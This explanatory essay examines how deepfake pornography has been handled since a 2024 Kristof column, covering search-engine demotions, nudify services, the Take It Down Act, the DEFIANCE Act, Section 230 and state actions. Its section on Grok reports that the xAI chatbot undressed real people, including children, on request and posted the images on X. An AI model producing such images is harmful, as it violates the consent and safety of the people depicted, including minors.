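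MrDeepFakes shut down in early May 2025, about a year after Google began to demote it. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data loss made it impossible to continue. The notice did not name the provider or say why it left. The Take It Down Act, which Congress had passed about a week earlier, may have influenced the provider, but the notice didn't mention it.

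MrDeepFakes was still running after a year of demotion in search results but closed as soon as a technical supplier left, which suggests that search was not strictly essential to it. This resembles what Kristof had argued about Pornhub in 2020, that an abusive site is vulnerable through the companies it depends on, though he had directed his 2024 column at search engines rather than technical suppliers. The closure doesn't prove him wrong about search, because NCOSE had asked Google to remove the site completely and Google only lowered it in the results. Nobody knows whether the site could have survived complete removal.

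### Search engines in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it was using StopNCII for Bing's image results, and Google announced a partnership with StopNCII a year later. In February 2026 Google simplified its removal process again. PPC Land's *Google just made removing your explicit images from search way easier* (2026) describes a menu next to each image where a victim can select "It shows a sexual image of me" without looking for a separate form.

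These measures do little about nudify services. The services deliver each picture to the customer who ordered it and typically don't display it on their own pages, so victims have nothing to report, there is no hash to match, and the sites don't accumulate the removals that would trigger a demotion. Indicator noticed this gap within days of the July 2024 changes. It also found that Google was still running ads for such services despite its ban. Nine searches brought up 15 different ads for ten apps or websites. Indicator attributed this to mistakes and thought the teams responsible needed more resources.

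In October 2025, 404 Media reported an Institute for Strategic Dialogue finding that simple searches on Google and Bing still easily turned up nudify tools. The Fuller Project reported that Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, had concluded that Google was lagging behind on nudify services. The Fuller Project also blamed search engines for much of the services' growth that year and accused Google of breaking a 2024 pledge to remove or bury links to them. That seems to overstate the pledge, since the July 2024 announcement was about explicit fakes in search results and the sites that host them.

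On 22 August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Like Kristof, they argued that search engines limit what they show to people who ask about suicide or bomb-making, and should do the same for people who want to find or create deepfakes (State Attorneys General, 2025). They didn't cite him, so the comparison may not have come from the column. They also complained that many platforms made no apparent effort to limit these searches, and they included Yahoo in the complaint, although Kristof had cited it as proof that a search engine could keep deepfake sites out of its results.

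The attorneys general asked for warnings and for results that steer people away from both deepfake videos and the tools for making them. A search engine can do this by recognising search terms, without waiting for a victim to complain, so these measures would cover nudify services that Google's demotion largely misses.

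## The legal remedies he proposed and what became of them

Kristof gave his own legal proposals only two paragraphs. He favoured criminal laws against deepfakes but wrote, in the text that the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted, that "it's easy to pass a law and difficult to enforce it". He expected more from civil liability, arguing that if Congress amended Section 230 so that technology companies had to pay damages, the companies would police themselves and some deepfake businesses would collapse. He also thought it made sense to create a federal regulator for technology companies, like the commission that oversees older media, as Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado and others had proposed.

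### The argument for lawsuits

Kristof had good reason to worry about enforcement, since the police had told both Mani's family and Liu that they could do nothing. A victim who can sue doesn't need a prosecutor to take up her case, and she usually has to show only that her account is probably true.

His plan also targets defendants who are easy to find and able to pay, since Google and Microsoft have offices and assets in the United States. One change to either company's ranking system can also help thousands of women. The prospect of damages might well have changed some of Google's decisions. When Google turned down StopNCII, it was worried about censoring too much, and Section 230 largely protected it from lawsuits over images it failed to remove.

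Section 230 is a defence, so removing it wouldn't in itself give anyone a claim. A woman suing Google for linking to a fake of her would still need a law that made the company liable, and Kristof didn't say what that law should be. He also didn't say whether a company should be liable as soon as a fake appears or only after a victim reports it, which matters a great deal to a company that indexes billions of pages.

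His prediction that deepfake businesses would collapse is the weakest part of his argument. Section 230 probably doesn't protect nudify services. Many of these businesses are better protected by having owners who are anonymous or abroad, because victims are unlikely to collect damages from them even if a court awards them. Amending Section 230 would hurt such sites mostly indirectly, if hosts, advertisers and search engines dropped them for fear of being sued. That could close some of them, as MrDeepFakes closed after losing one supplier.

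A regulator could act without waiting for victims to sue, though it would have the same trouble with owners abroad. When Congress did impose a duty on platforms, it gave enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an existing agency that handles consumer protection.

### The Take It Down Act

That duty is in the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, traces it to the cases of two high school students whose classmates used nudify services on their pictures in October 2023. Their families called for federal action at a hearing the following June, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill. She does not mention Kristof's column in that account.

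The first half of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) is criminal law, the remedy Kristof supported but didn't expect much from. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a fake intimate image of an identifiable adult online without her consent, if the publisher intends harm or causes it. It exempts matters of public concern and anything she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. For a fake of a minor, prosecutors needn't prove lack of consent, but they must show an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if she is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if she is a minor.

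The test is slightly different for genuine images, where prosecutors must show that the victim had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that this can protect someone who agreed to have a picture taken but not shared.

The Act punishes people for publishing a fake or threatening to, but not for making one. A reasonable person must also be unable to tell the fake from a real image, so a crude one may not count. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message is not publishing, although at least one federal court has read the word more broadly under another law. The definition matters a great deal in schools, where boys often pass pictures from phone to phone.

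An advocate who had worked with members of Congress on earlier bills told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the criminal provisions were "basically good" but contained a "massive exception". The Act exempts a person who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". Read literally, this exemption might protect a man who posts a sex video of himself and his former girlfriend.

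### The 48-hour rule and search engines

The second half took effect a year later, on 19 May 2026. A covered platform must give victims a way to request removal and take down the image within 48 hours of a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Under the FTC's guidance for businesses, people must be able to file a request without an account. The guidance also suggests that platforms use hashing to block reuploads of removed images and share the hashes with StopNCII.

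Kristof's main targets are probably not covered. The rule applies to public websites, apps and services that mainly provide a forum for what users post, or that publish, curate, host or make available nonconsensual intimate imagery in the regular course of business. The FTC's examples of covered platforms are social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming. The rule excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mostly carry material they select themselves. The Act does not mention search engines. Google Search is not mainly a forum for users' posts. It makes deepfakes available in a loose sense, but a court would have to stretch the definition to call that its regular business.

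Shortly before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). This is weak evidence about Bing, because Microsoft runs many other services.

It is less clear whether a search engine could commit the crime of publishing. Section 230 would be no defence, but the Act has its own defence for anyone who merely provides access or a connection to a site that someone else controls. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the search engine published the image knowingly. The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2025 that how the defence applies to search engines "remains to be seen".

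The FTC began enforcing the removal rule on the day it took effect and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or offer no way to make them. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In the letters, the FTC faulted the sites for failing to provide a removal process but said it had made no formal finding against them.

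When the Act was still a bill, Indicator criticised it for offering "no recourse" against the services that make and profit from the pictures. The FTC's letters partly address that criticism, but a rule requiring the removal of pictures does little against services that usually don't display the ones they make.

In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked victims to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline. The agency had apparently not yet taken any platform to court under the Act, though a law firm's article on Mondaq reported some criminal enforcement. The Act doesn't let victims sue platforms that ignore their requests, so it lacks the pressure that Kristof thought would work best.

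### The free-speech objections

Miers, a law professor, accepts that nonconsensual intimate imagery is "a serious and gendered harm" but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". Her objection is based on how removal requests work. The person complaining signs the request, identifies the image, gives contact details and briefly states a good-faith belief that she did not consent. The platform then has two days to act. The Act protects it from being sued if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, but it risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful one, so a cautious company will remove almost anything that someone reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics also complain that the user who posted the picture has no way to challenge the decision.

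Law firms that advise platforms have similar worries. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) warned of self-censorship. Perkins Coie described how a false complaint could make it safer for a company to delete a post than to review the request carefully. For example, a company might decide that a post by a user named Jane is not intimate imagery and leave it up, and the FTC might then investigate. The obvious defence is to show the FTC the post, but a federal privacy law restricts what many platforms may disclose about users' communications, so Jane might sue.

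Critics also feared political abuse. Trump told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, quoted by Indicator, said Congress was building a "censorship machine" for a man who had promised to misuse it.

Indicator took Trump's promise seriously but doubted that he needed the Act, since Meta had already changed its content moderation to suit him before he took office. Indicator also had evidence that voluntary removal fails. Researchers led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan reported AI-made nudes to X, some as nonconsensual images and some as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations and none of the others. Platforms can face legal consequences for ignoring a copyright complaint, but in 2025 no comparable federal rule existed for intimate images.

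The constitutional case against the law's criminal provisions looks fairly weak. The highest courts of six states have upheld similar laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery, and most applied the strictest test for laws that restrict speech. But those laws had no removal rule, so the decisions don't settle whether the 48-hour rule is constitutional.

The critics are probably right that some lawful pictures will disappear. Performers who post their own nude images are obvious targets for malicious complaints, and they are the same group that lost income after Kristof's Pornhub column. It will be hard to tell how often this happens, because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or reject. Kristof's plan would make the problem worse, because a company that could owe large damages for any fake it failed to catch would have reason to remove doubtful images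 before anyone complained.

### The DEFIANCE Act and Section 230

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a federal right to sue, though mainly not the people Kristof had in mind. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of her, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known, or recklessly ignored, that she didn't consent. According to *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) by Semblen, a site that tracks members' positions on bills, damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 in cases linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue from the time she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, and a court could let her use a pseudonym.

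The bill would cover some fakes that the Take It Down Act misses. It would apply to making images as well as sharing them, and labelling an image as fake would not be a defense. It would also let a victim sue a customer who ordered a picture from a nudify service. But she would have to identify him first, and many defendants in school cases would be teenagers with no money to pay damages.

Kristof wanted to hold companies responsible if they could change how fakes spread, but the DEFIANCE Act leaves Section 230 intact. A search engine or social network would therefore normally still be protected from liability when someone else made and posted the image. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, considers the Act's focus on makers and distributors an advantage because it doesn't discourage lawful speech. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that under the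 2024 version, platforms making good-faith efforts to remove deepfakes could still face a flood of lawsuits. Her fear seems exaggerated as long as Section 230 remains in force.

Some free-speech advocates who dislike removal rules support the DEFIANCE Act. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, says the bill keeps online speech safe from censorship. The Center for Democracy & Technology endorsed the 2024 version. OpenAI has also called on the House to pass the bill.

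The Senate unanimously passed the bill in July 2024 and again on 13 January 2026. About a week later, at an event described in the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC*, the bill's House sponsors, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee, urged Speaker Mike Johnson to hold a vote. Johnson said in July that he supported the bill. Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don't Want To Pass It* relays a Politico report that some Republicans didn't want to give Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible presidential campaign. Ocasio-Cortez blamed Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee.

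Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a House vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). On 2 December the Senate's bill was still pending in the House. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

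Neither of these measures makes the change to Section 230 that Kristof wanted. The Take It Down Act doesn't specify how its removal rule fits with Section 230. If the FTC sued a platform, the platform could argue that Section 230 still protected it, and the FTC could reply that the new Act overrides Section 230 in such cases. The Congressional Research Service expected that a court might have to decide.

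Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported in June that a broader bill on AI likenesses, covering much more than sexual images, would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed.

### Grok and the blame for AI companies

Kristof wrote that AI companies "aren't as culpable as Google", though he thought they could have been more careful. For example, Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn told him that developers train their models on images collected from the internet but can exclude websites that include child sexual abuse, which makes it harder for the models to generate such images.

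Kristof's ranking made some sense in early 2024, when the fakes he described came from specialised services and deepfake video sites got their viewers largely through search. It fits poorly with what happened around New Year 2026, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photos of real people, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise undress them. Users could request this publicly on X, which xAI also owned, and Grok posted the result there. The same company made the images, published them and supplied the audience, so viewers could find them without a search engine.

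Masnick (2026) writes that Musk drew attention to the trend when he asked Grok to put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect". After reports that users were doing this to children, he said that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people accused of using it to make child sexual abuse material. Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued a user.

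Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok posted rely on samples or automated classification. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that roughly 3 million of the 4.6 million or so posted over 11 days were sexualised. The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of about 4.4 million images posted over nine days were sexualised images of women.

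The centre's total is higher partly because it also included men and children and covered two more days. The centre counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, and did not separate altered photos of real people from images of people Grok had invented. So neither figure is a count of victims or of nonconsensual nudes. Even if only a small fraction of the images showed real people who had not agreed, that would be a very large number for less than two weeks. The total count of deepfake videos that Kristof relied on was under 100,000, although a video and a picture are hardly equivalent.

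Portnoff's advice would have done little to prevent this. A model doesn't need to be trained on abuse images to put a child in a bikini, because it can combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and of swimwear. Filtering the training data can still make the worst material harder to produce, which is all she claimed. To stop the Grok images, xAI needed to refuse the requests or check the results before posting them.

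The Take It Down Act also does not clearly cover the bikini pictures, since its definition of an intimate image depends on nudity or sexual conduct. Section 230 probably protects xAI less than it protects Google, because Grok produced the pictures itself. If the lawsuits succeed on that point, AI companies will be easier to sue than the search engines, which Kristof thought more culpable.

### Minnesota and New York

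Minnesota has targeted the tools directly. A 2025 state senate proposal would have fined nudify services up to $500,000 for each user in the state, and the state has since passed a law against "nudification" technology. In July 2026, xAI asked a federal court to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) condemned Grok and the nudify services but agreed with xAI that the law was far too broad. A ban on the technology can affect general-purpose image editors as well as services built to undress people, and a company like xAI can afford to fight it. Small nudify services based abroad may ignore it.

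New York prosecutors acted more directly in September 2026 by seizing 12 sites. Prosecutors can use a seizure to take a site offline without waiting for a victim to win damages, which helps when owners hide their names. The owner may still open another site under a new address.
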